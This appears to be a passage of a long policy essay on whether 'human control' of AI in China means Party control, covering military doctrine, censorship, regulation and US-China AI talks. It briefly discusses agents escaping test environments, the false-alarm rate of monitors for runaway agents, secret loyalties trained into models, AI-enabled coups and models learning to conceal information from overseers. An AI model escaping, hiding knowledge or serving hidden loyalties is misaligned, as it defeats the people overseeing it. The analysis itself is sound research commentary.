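An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it always stays under human control. People can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with the laws of war.

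The Chinese definition lists the five characteristics as basic features of an unacceptable weapon, which most naturally means that a weapon must have all five. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. A drone that chose and attacked enemy radars by itself for six hours, ignoring every signal from base, would be lethal, autonomous and impossible to terminate. But it would not count as unacceptable, because it would attack only radars and learn nothing. It would not count as acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. Many of the weapons that worry other governments fall between the two categories, so a ban on unacceptable weapons would not cover them.

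The paper does at least treat the ability to stop a weapon as part of human control, while most of the Chinese documents on civilian AI include nothing comparable. But the paper does not specify who must hold that power, so it could be a soldier with a handset, a general or a political leader.

Human control over nuclear weapons is understood to mean control by particular people. On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. In the United States, the president has this control and is the only person who can order a nuclear strike. In China, nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the supreme military command, which Xi chairs. Both leaders could accept the statement without giving up anything because it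 left each of them in charge.

AI could still affect the decision without making it. The US Defense Department reports that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. A leader would then have minutes to decide, relying mostly on a computer's assessment of the attack. The Lima statement does not cover this use of AI.

China has continued to urge caution over military AI. Its deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, Sun Lei, called on governments in September 2026 to be careful with the technology to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times. Five months earlier Chen had published an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, that presented military AI as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, as MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare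 as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports. These positions are compatible, because a government can want to prevent an arms race and also want to avoid falling behind if one happens.

### The Party commands the gun

Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. The Party's constitution now calls for the Party to exercise "absolute leadership" over the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the National Defence Law places the armed forces under the Party. The Party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, normally with the same members. In most units a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a Party committee decides important questions.

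These rules guard mainly against disloyal officers rather than machines. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, accused them of undermining the system that gives the chairman final responsibility.

If an officer orders a swarm of drones to attack a convoy, then sees civilians on the screen and calls off the attack against his superiors' instructions, he serves the purpose of human control set out in the 2022 working paper but violates the doctrine of absolute leadership. Other armies face the same conflict, and the laws of war oblige soldiers everywhere to refuse plainly unlawful orders. China differs in that final authority belongs to a party rather than to a government that voters or a legislature could remove.

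Chinese military writers disagree about how much to leave to machines. Some expect future combat to move faster than people can think. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, describes this idea and takes its title from a Chinese officer's term for the point at which human minds can no longer keep up. On that view, requiring a person to approve each shot is a weakness. A 2025 article in *PLA Daily* argued instead that humans should plan and AI should carry out the plan, because a machine cannot be held responsible for what it does.

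Chinese journal articles also raise doubts about whether the technology works. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) reviewed dozens of them and found concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Armies usually keep people involved for practical reasons like these, which would weaken as the systems improved.

Party control could make the leadership either less or more willing to hand military decisions to AI. A leadership that demands absolute obedience has good reason to refuse weapons that no one can recall. But the same leadership has long complained that many of its officers cannot judge a situation, make decisions or handle surprises, which are among the faults the PLA calls the "five incapables". An AI system doesn't take bribes or plot with generals, and it sends information straight to the top. A leader who distrusts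 his officers might therefore prefer to rely on AI, even though this would reduce the human judgement that China promises in its papers for the United Nations.

### Where the chain breaks

On paper, reports move up to the centre and orders come down within hours, but China's record with other emergencies is less reassuring. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built a network through which hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to Beijing. In Wuhan at the end of 2019, officials kept early cases of the new coronavirus from being reported promptly through it. Party control had slowed the warning. The mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later described this control on state television, saying that a local government could release information only after it had authorisation.

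Local governments have a further motive for not reporting AI incidents to Beijing. They compete to become centres of the industry and pay generous subsidies to attract companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A city that has spent years trying to attract a laboratory will not be eager to tell Beijing that the laboratory's agents have broken out of a test environment. Under the four-hour rule, the first report goes to a provincial office, where officials may have the same motive.

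Ministries can also compete with one another. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the science ministry led on AI after 2017 and the CAC after 2020, and the economic planning agency has since posed a growing challenge, with budgets and careers depending on the outcome. Such rivalries can leave companies with contradictory instructions. In November 2009 the press and publications regulator ordered NetEase to stop charging players and registering new ones for the online game *World of Warcraft*. The culture ministry said publicly that the regulator had exceeded its authority, and NetEase kept the game online while the two argued. A similar dispute could arise under the May 2026 Opinions on agents, which do not provide for a disagreement between the CAC and a sector regulator over a recall.

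For China's industry ministry, control meant that the state heard early about security flaws, which companies sometimes report late. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used on a vast number of servers, to the American foundation that maintains it. The engineer was following normal practice among security researchers, who first tell the people able to repair a flaw. The ministry learned of the flaw on 9 December, from another organisation, and suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on threats.

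Didi was bolder and listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although the CAC had reportedly suggested that it wait. Regulators opened an investigation within days and imposed the record fine a year later. A suggestion from the CAC, which is both a Party and a state office, is meant to work like an order, but Didi's managers did not treat it as one until they had been punished.

Officials may themselves have something to hide. In the summer of 2022 an anonymous seller offered to sell data that he said came from the Shanghai police and covered a billion people. Journalists confirmed parts of it by calling people listed in it. The police made no public statement, and censors removed discussion of the leak. The bodies that were supposed to receive a report of the leak and punish the failure belonged to the same system as the police.

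Outside checks could help where a company or an official has reason to stay silent. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as the American developer Anthropic has. Under Chinese standards, developers can commission safety assessments from third parties, and outside experts are expected to test open models. Those experts can examine what a company publishes, but the company still chooses who examines the systems it does not release.

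## Whether human control and party control can be told apart

Most of the people who control AI in China, from the engineer who halts a model to the official who orders the halt, answer in some way to the Party. "Human control" might therefore be just a euphemism for party control. People who write about Chinese AI policy, or help make it, hold three different views on this.

Party theorists treat human control and Party control as one. Yang Xiujun (2024), a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, lists upholding the Party's leadership and putting the people at the centre side by side among the ways to carry out Xi's ideas on AI. The official reasoning behind this pairing is the unity view, which holds that the people control AI when bodies under the Party's leadership control it. Its premise is much older than AI and also appears in writing on other subjects. An article on workplace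 safety in Hunan Daily (2026), a provincial Party newspaper, describes the Communist Party as the people's party and the interests of the great majority as the start and end of all its work.

Others put human control first and leave the question of who exercises it for later, because the Party could not control a system that no human can control. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Gao Wen, who directs a large Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. Such a system could ignore the Central Committee as well as its customers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the hopeful conclusion that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

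Colville quotes Clark's sentence in his China Media Project article to reject it, and he is among those who think human control and party control diverge. On this view, an AI system can be perfectly obedient and still work against most of the people it affects. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that Beijing's proposals for global governance put sovereignty and state control first and make no commitments on rights. Ryan and colleagues describe how the Party gains from this kind of control by using language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads.

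### Five cases

The views lead to different verdicts on particular systems. In the table, the user is whoever gives the system its instructions. No official document covers these cases by name, so the last column applies the documents' wording to them.

| Case | Is the user in control? | Is the Party? | Is anyone? | "Controllable" under the official texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses a political question | Only enough to leave | Yes, through the content rules | Yes | Yes |
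| An agent leaves its test environment | No | No | No, unless someone can cut off its access | No |
| A Chinese firm ships an uncensored model | Yes | Over the firm, but not over the answers | Yes | No under the content rules; arguably yes under the 2018 standard for IT products |
| Foreigners modify an open-weight model | Yes, each over their own copy | No | Over each copy, but not over all of them | Unclear: leaders encourage open release, and the Framework lists its risks |
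| A very capable system obeys only a few leaders | Only if the user is one of them | Its top leaders are; the rest of the Party is not | Yes | Yes under the 2023 and 2026 texts; no under the 2021 norms |

Colville gives an example of the refusal. He asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also praised the government's efforts. An engineer concerned only with whether developers can steer a model would find no fault with these answers, because the models did roughly what their developers had trained them to do.

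A defender of the unity view could say that the user has lost nothing either, because laws against separatism protect her along with everyone else, much as a speed limiter in a lorry protects its driver. But the driver can read the speed limit on a road sign and campaign to raise it, while the user cannot see the questions that companies use to test their models. If she campaigns for Uyghur culture, she may also be one of the people the drafters meant to restrict.

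All three views agree that when an agent breaks out of its test environment, the user, the company and the Party have all lost control of it. This is the only row of the table where the answers for the user and the Party match. The control-first view is strongest here, though even this case depends on how control is defined. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, finds no established meaning of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. Writers generally understand it as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of their definition of control counts as losing it. A regulator who defines control of a chatbot as keeping its answers lawful could therefore call an uncensored model out of control even if its user directs its every step.

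The uncensored model can also meet the requirements of one official text and fail those of another. If a Chinese firm skipped the political training and let customers run the model on their own computers, it could not take their data, operate the product remotely or cut them off. The model would therefore satisfy all three user rights in the 2018 standard for "secure and controllable" IT products. It would fail the test for filing, though, and the CAC could fine the firm or close its service, so the Party would still have control over the firm after losing control over the model's output.

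In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. The Global AI Governance Initiative requires suppliers to obey local law, which leaves American users free to do what American law allows. Xi encouraged open source again in his Shanghai speech. In DigiChina's *Forum* on that speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks one reason is the chance to make the world dependent on Chinese tools.

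Dependence on Chinese models and data gives the Party influence abroad without giving it control. Wang warns that the limits built into Chinese models spread with them, and Yang and Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that censored text also shapes models built in democracies. But neither the Party nor the Chinese developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on a server in Ohio.

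An AI system that obeys only a few leaders is the hardest case for the unity view. It satisfies the sixteen characters, since it is always under human control. But the Party has about 100 million members, a Central Committee and congresses that in principle choose its leaders, and its constitution requires collective leadership and forbids personality cults. If one system did the work of the police, the army and the civil service and took orders from five people, the Central Committee could no longer remove those five. Loyal Party members would therefore have their own reasons to object, but they would find little support in the documents on AI published since 2023.

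The phrase "secure and controllable" is therefore an unreliable sign of human control. Under the content rules, officials would deny that an uncensored model is controllable even though its users control it completely, and they could call the leaders' system controllable even though almost nobody controls it.

### Does censorship make AI harder to control?

Party control could also affect how well anyone, including the Party, can control AI. It might weaken control through two mechanisms, each supported by some evidence.

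People hide faults, as the cover-up of a disease in Wuhan showed. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe why surveillance software has the same problem. In a dictatorship, they write, data is political capital. Local officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance. Vendors overstate how reliable their products are. Leaders then receive bad numbers from a machine and trust them more than they would if the numbers came from a person.

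Few outsiders can correct the numbers. The Human Rights Foundation's statement *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) reports that the authorities have systematically silenced the journalists, labour advocates and lawyers who challenge harms from AI. An official who hides a protest has much the same motive to hide an escaped AI agent, though neither source covers accidents with agents.

The other mechanism is censored data. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that repression deprives AI of the information it needs to repress. People who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language, so the software is trained on few honest examples of dissent and recognises it poorly. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang tested this on 10 million Weibo posts, which he scored with a political sensitivity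 model used by a Chinese social media company. The abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately the AI censored.

Censors can add foreign posts to the training data, but this only partly helps. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that Weibo slang differs too much from political talk on Western platforms, and that in simulations the gain was too small to offset the loss. Law concludes that censors still need people to judge ambiguous cases.

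The software does better with words it already recognizes. At a parade in September 2025, microphones caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to a very old age. A user of the messaging service WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message appeared on his desktop but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

Repression does not deprive every kind of AI of data, since cameras record faces whether or not people speak freely. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a loop in which surveillance supplies data for AI research and the research improves surveillance.

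Yang's result is a problem for party control over citizens, but it has little bearing on human control over AI, since an AI system that censors poorly is no harder to switch off than one that censors well. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the argument to the models themselves. A model that has never seen undesirable text may fail to tell it from acceptable text, so a government that insists on censorship should apply it after training. Chinese standards call for both a clean training corpus and a model that can recognize what to refuse, and the first may make the second harder to achieve.

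The same book also argues that authoritarian regimes often struggle to build accurate foundation models. Chinese laboratories have since come close to the American frontier, despite any harm censorship does to their models. Filtering can also be useful, as when developers in other countries remove texts on biological weapons from training data so that their models will have trouble explaining the subject. Whether a filter helps with control depends on what it removes and whether the people testing the model still understand the missing subject.

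A more worrying possibility is that political training teaches a model to conceal information. Safety researchers want a model to report what it knows and what it has done, but a model that learns to deny events it has read about gets practice at hiding what it knows. Its overseers may then find it harder to tell an approved evasion from one the model invented. This is a conjecture, since no experiment has settled whether the habit spreads in this way, but engineers could test it by comparing versions of one model with and without the political training.

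### The case that party control helps

The Party's long practice of licensing things and shutting them down may also strengthen human control. Since March 2022 the CAC has required large platforms to register their recommendation algorithms, and that August it published the first batch of filings, from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that companies must update their filings when the systems change, and a major update can trigger a security review. Regulators in many countries could not say which company runs which algorithm. Schaefer expects more pre-release testing for dangerous abilities soon, along with stricter rules on what companies may publish.

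A sceptic can reply that none of this matters because the Party may disregard its own rules. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2023 that foreign analysts often dismiss Chinese AI regulations on these grounds, and it counted this among the traps of international commentary. The objection has force for rules that protect citizens from officials, because the Party would have to restrain itself. It has much less force for duties on companies, because a company that hides a dangerous model cannot rely on the Party to overlook it, and the Party's unchecked power makes the threat of closure more believable.

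During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. In 2022, when savers in Henan tried to reach their banks to protest after a corruption scandal, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. The software remained under its operators' control and did what they wanted, but the savers had no workable way to appeal.

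Later that year the central government also reversed course quickly. Protests against the pandemic controls spread in November, and on 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the pattern "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten controls around sensitive moments and then loosen them abruptly. The ability to change a nationwide system within weeks would be valuable for controlling AI. But the correction came after nearly three years, and the authorities then detained some of the protesters.

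They explain the whiplash partly with arithmetic. Suppose software classifies both threats and innocent people correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one person in 10,000 is a threat. In a population of a million, it flags 99 of the 100 threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so about one flagged person in a hundred is a real threat. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more threats.

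The same arithmetic applies to monitors that look for runaway agents, in China or anywhere else. If 100 of a company's million agent sessions go wrong and its monitor is 99 per cent accurate, staff get about 10,000 false alarms. But these mistakes do much less harm than false alarms about citizens, because pausing an innocent agent for an hour does not create a grievance that spreads. A government can therefore be far more suspicious of software than of citizens, which is a practical reason to keep the two kinds of monitoring apart.

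Party control probably strengthens human control over products that companies sell to the public, since regulators know about them and can shut them down. It probably weakens human control where the first warning has to come from an insider with something to lose by giving it, as when an agent escapes inside a laboratory. Licensing does not strengthen human control over systems that the Party itself runs, because the Party is then both licensor and operator.

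### Rulers who no longer need supporters

Political scientists have studied the limits on dictators' power for decades. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* uses Milan Svolik's account, in which authoritarian rulers face the threat of revolutions and palace coups, and traditionally respond by repressing people or buying them off. Both responses depend on other people's cooperation, since soldiers must be willing to shoot and officials must be willing to pass on orders.

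*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI that follows their commands performed the state's key functions. Feldstein's *Artificial intelligence and digital repression* describes an early form of this change. AI helps autocrats deal with agents who may be disloyal, costs less than traditional surveillance, and works especially well against challengers from outside the regime.

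China is still far from this. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that "stability maintenance", the official term for domestic security work, cost 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1.19 trillion. He expects this spending to continue because the system needs human overseers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that better AI will not solve autocrats' dilemma. They accept that it can confirm a known suspect's identity, filter predictable content and sort leads for human reviewers. But they argue that it cannot reliably identify future dissidents among millions of people, because dissidents are rare, citizens adapt, and officials distort the data. Their argument is persuasive about prediction, but it does not answer the argument about coalitions, because a machine that replaces a soldier only has to follow orders.

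One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 Iranians protested in all 31 provinces despite AI-driven street cameras, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. To do this it had to find enough people willing to fire, which a regime with obedient armed machines would not need to do.

Tom Davidson describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power (Wiblin, 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*). Plotters could subvert an existing army that relies on AI, a private group could build its own automated force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last route does not fit China as it stands, because the checks there are mostly inside the Party. A comparable step would be for a leader to use AI to escape the Central Committee's checks.

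Davidson also warns that a developer could train secret loyalties into a model and that outsiders would struggle to detect them. Such a model might pass every test in the Chinese standard and still serve one man or one company. The Party has guarded against disloyal officers since Mao, so it has a strong interest in checks that reveal whom a model really obeys. Citizens share this interest, but they would also want the checks to cover loyalty to the Party leadership.

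Critics of the control-first view say that it would help such a group, since a usurper needs an AI that can be steered perfectly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power must trust it and cannot easily have other people watch it. This would make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The commenter concedes that an AI that seized a country on instruction and handed it over would at least have shown obedience. Still, the argument gives people who worry only about runaway AI a reason to fear control by a narrow group.

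Concentrated power does not necessarily lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts one must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It also notes that wide access to powerful AI has its own dangers, because nobody may be able to monitor it. On this account, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions are among the things that matter. Those tests are more useful than counting how many people have control, and they apply to any country.

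### Whose control, in other countries?

With American models too, "human control" means control by someone other than the users. The company holds the weights, writes the rules on what the model refuses, and can change or withdraw the model overnight. It may use its most advanced systems internally for months before release, and during that time the public may not know they exist.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this last situation. A company's internal systems could give it abilities that people associate with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that are supposed to go with them. The company might gain power unintentionally if a government came to depend on its systems for critical operations. A few insiders might also plan to take power, since a coup with advanced AI would need far fewer human conspirators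 than a traditional one.

A US president could also hold such control. He commands the armed forces, and the Defense Production Act lets him require companies to put defence orders first, though lawyers dispute how far that power extends to the training of a model. Davidson's third route begins with an elected leader. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that authoritarian practices, including the expansion of surveillance, are not confined to authoritarian regimes, and that AI makes them cheaper and hides who is accountable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the concentration of power in companies and in states as different routes to similar outcomes, both of which leave individuals with less agency.

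Several of the five cases would be much the same in the United States. An American user whose chatbot refuses a question can do little except stop using it, and nobody can control an escaped agent. A system that obeys only a few leaders is no better if those leaders are executives in California. The countries differ most on the uncensored model, because an American firm that releases one generally breaks no law.

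The larger difference is what people can do about the controller. An American who dislikes the limits a company puts on its chatbot can switch to a rival with looser ones, criticise the company in print, sue it, or vote for someone who promises to regulate it. A company can sue the president, and courts sometimes rule against him. A Chinese user can also change chatbots, but every legal one must follow the same political limits. She can complain about a company, and the state media sometimes join in, but she cannot campaign against the Party that sets the limits.

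These American checks are real, but they are weaker than they look for the most advanced systems. Competition does not help if only two or three companies have such a system, and a court case takes years. If *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is right that a temporary lead can become permanent dominance, a slow check may come too late. The comparison therefore shows that the American public has some means of removing whoever controls AI, but that powerful AI could make those means useless. It does not show that human control is safe in one country and false in the other.

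### What each side can answer

Defenders of the unity view can argue that no voter approved the rules American companies write for their chatbots, while the Party at least claims to act for the whole people and can overrule any company in the country. They can add that the Party has the most to lose from a disaster, since it cannot blame a predecessor or hand over to an opposition. The argument still assumes that the Party and the public want the same thing. The Henan case counts against this, since the savers were part of the people and officials stopped them in the name of public health. HRF also warns that if critics cannot speak, the absence of visible opposition to AI is not evidence of consensus.

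Supporters of the control-first view can concede all this and keep their main point, that a free press, an independent court and a loyal Party committee are equally useless against a system that ignores them. They can also point to signs that Beijing is paying more attention to safety. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches but that Xi has now given it a prominent place, which she links to the progress of Chinese models. In the same forum, however, Rebecca Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that international researchers do.

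This view is weak because engineers cannot build a way to stop an AI system first and choose its owner later. Someone must hold the password from the first day, so the choice of who steers is part of the design. If the tools work well, the first holders will be hard to dislodge. Work on steering is still useful, but the people who do it should ask for a second holder or an outside inspector at the same time.

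Proponents of the divergence view have to explain why they single out China, and why so much of the Framework deals with agents and shutdown if the purpose of control is political. Colville answers that the Party's kind of control is itself a danger. He cites Benjamin Hilton, a writer on AI safety, who lists among AI's catastrophic risks its potential to help authoritarian regimes "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion". An accurate test for escaped agents does nothing about that danger. This answers those who think safety work excuses political control, but it does not show that the safety work is insincere or give any reason to refuse a good test.

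Supporters of the divergence view could find better evidence in an essay that the Party journal *Qiushi* published under the pen name Wen Ping two days before Xi's Shanghai speech. Wen Ping warns that a deeper danger than fake videos or lost jobs arises when AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while the ordinary public can neither understand nor question how it works. In Wen Ping's view, people then become data points and are no longer the masters of technology. Wen Ping traces the worship of algorithms to Western instrumental rationalism and calls for laws, ethics reviews, accountable companies and better education, so that the public can understand AI and keep its power to choose.

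Ryan and Colville could agree with almost all of that passage. When Colville asked Zhipu's model about Taiwan, it denied that Taiwan had ever democratised. A Chinese user who gets that answer is receiving information from a system she cannot question. Wen Ping blames AI, and companies that abuse it, for putting users in this position. He proposes ways to hold platforms and developers to account, but no way for the public to hold the regulator to account.

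## What the difference means for agreements with other governments

Diplomats can agree that AI must stay under human control without asking how each country's public holds its regulators to account. Each government decides who exercises that control at home. In China it is the Party and the regulators it leads, and in the United States it is companies, courts and elected officials. Neither government wants a system that nobody can direct or stop, and an agreement can rest on that. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, since it left each leader in charge of his own arsenal.

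The phrase is no longer enough once one side has to rely on the people who control the other side's AI. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent, running on the company's own servers, breaks into an American hospital's network. American officials could report the break-in to Beijing without knowing which humans control the agent, but that question would matter if they asked for it to be switched off. The customer who gave the agent its task, the company and the CAC could each claim the decision, and the officials would need to know whose refusal was final. Party control might help, because the CAC can order a Chinese company to suspend a service. If Beijing made the same request about an American company's agent, the president's legal power to order a halt would be less certain.

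### Promises that do and do not need a named controller

A ban on systems that copy themselves to other computers prohibits a behaviour that engineers can test for without knowing who runs the system. But if negotiators made an exception for authorised copying, they would have to agree on who may authorise it, which would bring back the question of control.

Incident notices also work without a shared idea of control, as long as the two sides define an incident by its damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the notices would probably focus on events that badly injure people or damage the economy. His example is a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system launched by mistake. A definition based on "AI risks" would cause trouble, because the first risk on the list that China's security minister published in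 September was hostile forces spreading political rumours with AI. If Beijing reported a fake video of Xi as an emergency, Washington would have to decide whether to treat political speech as an AI accident.

Governments could also exchange methods for testing models before release, while each keeps its own list of forbidden answers. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that Beijing and Washington next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such a rule would not cover models that a company uses only internally, unless the negotiators defined "release" to include them. It would also do little about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

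Three other kinds of promise can't avoid the question of who controls AI:

- **Values.** A joint test of whether a model follows human values would need an answer key. China's filing standard counts a reply that harms the national image as a failure, while an American tester might fail a model for refusing to discuss Tiananmen.
- **Shutdown orders.** A duty to stop a dangerous system means little until the parties agree on who may order it and whether a foreign government's request counts.
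- **Inspection.** If each government inspects its own companies, the agreement is easy to sign but depends on trust. If the text requires "independent" inspectors, the parties must decide whom they should be independent of. Chinese testing bodies generally answer to the state, and American evaluators often depend on the companies for access.

### What China has signed and founded

About thirty governments, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The declaration avoids all three meanings of control. The signatories agreed that AI should be safe and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and that international cooperation is the best way to address many of its risks. "Human-centric" is close to the Chinese principle 以人为本 and is just as vague about which people decide. The declaration doesn't oblige anyone to report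 incidents or allow inspections.

China's own institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed such a body in July 2025, and governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Associated Press) that 29 countries signed with China, while Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (the German broadcaster DW), counts 29 signatories in all. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries.

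Neither report mentions a power to inspect companies or halt systems. Chinese officials describe the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance. The benefits China has announced for developing countries and members concern access to technology: training places, a Chinese weather-warning tool for 30 countries, and easier export licences, which the Commerce Ministry promised alongside its draft controls. Governments that join for these benefits have little reason to argue about who controls a model in Shanghai.

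### One dialogue with two names

The talks with the United States could matter more for safety, because the two countries build most of the leading models. Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a Commerce Ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the round.

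On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). It said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese announcement referred to a "dialogue on artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Two days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

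The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers usually use it for systems far more capable than people. The difference is harmless in a title, but if the two sides promised to report "super intelligence incidents", one could argue that an ordinary AI office agent that had hacked a bank did not qualify.

They also agreed on a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House document doesn't specify which agencies will run the channel or which incidents should trigger it, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. The Greek technology site InfoCom adds that the document gives no starting date and doesn't settle what information each side will share. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would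 be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents provide part of such a system. They apply only after damage has occurred, so Beijing might have no information to pass on about a model that had deceived its testers but caused no damage.

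In November the two governments' language on control moved closer, though neither Bessent nor Xi specified which humans should be in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to exchange practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for more coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the English wording in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

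Bessent then announced a military agreement, telling CNBC on 20 November that both presidents thought no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a weaker condition than human control, since an officer who approves a machine's plan after ten seconds is involved but may not be in control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike.

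The evidence that China accepted even this condition is weak. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no limits on weapons. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) reported for TechRadar in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, but public reports do not make clear whether it took place or what it produced.

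### Willingness, diplomacy or influence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is optimistic about Chinese statements. Its July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, presents them as evidence that China has been willing to engage since at least 2017. Besides Xi's speech, the memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. It also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

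Zhang's remark is the most useful of these to a negotiator, because it describes an ability that someone could test. Other parts of the memo are weaker evidence of government policy. Several of its strongest warnings about extinction come from scientists, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who cannot make commitments for the state. MIRI also quotes Xi on human control but leaves out the next sentence of the speech, in which he complains about countries that overstretch national security.

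Others interpret the same diplomacy as competition. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that the new organisation could be China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. He saw Xi's speech as a signal to developing countries that China can be a reliable partner. Vaid describes Xi's vision as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance.

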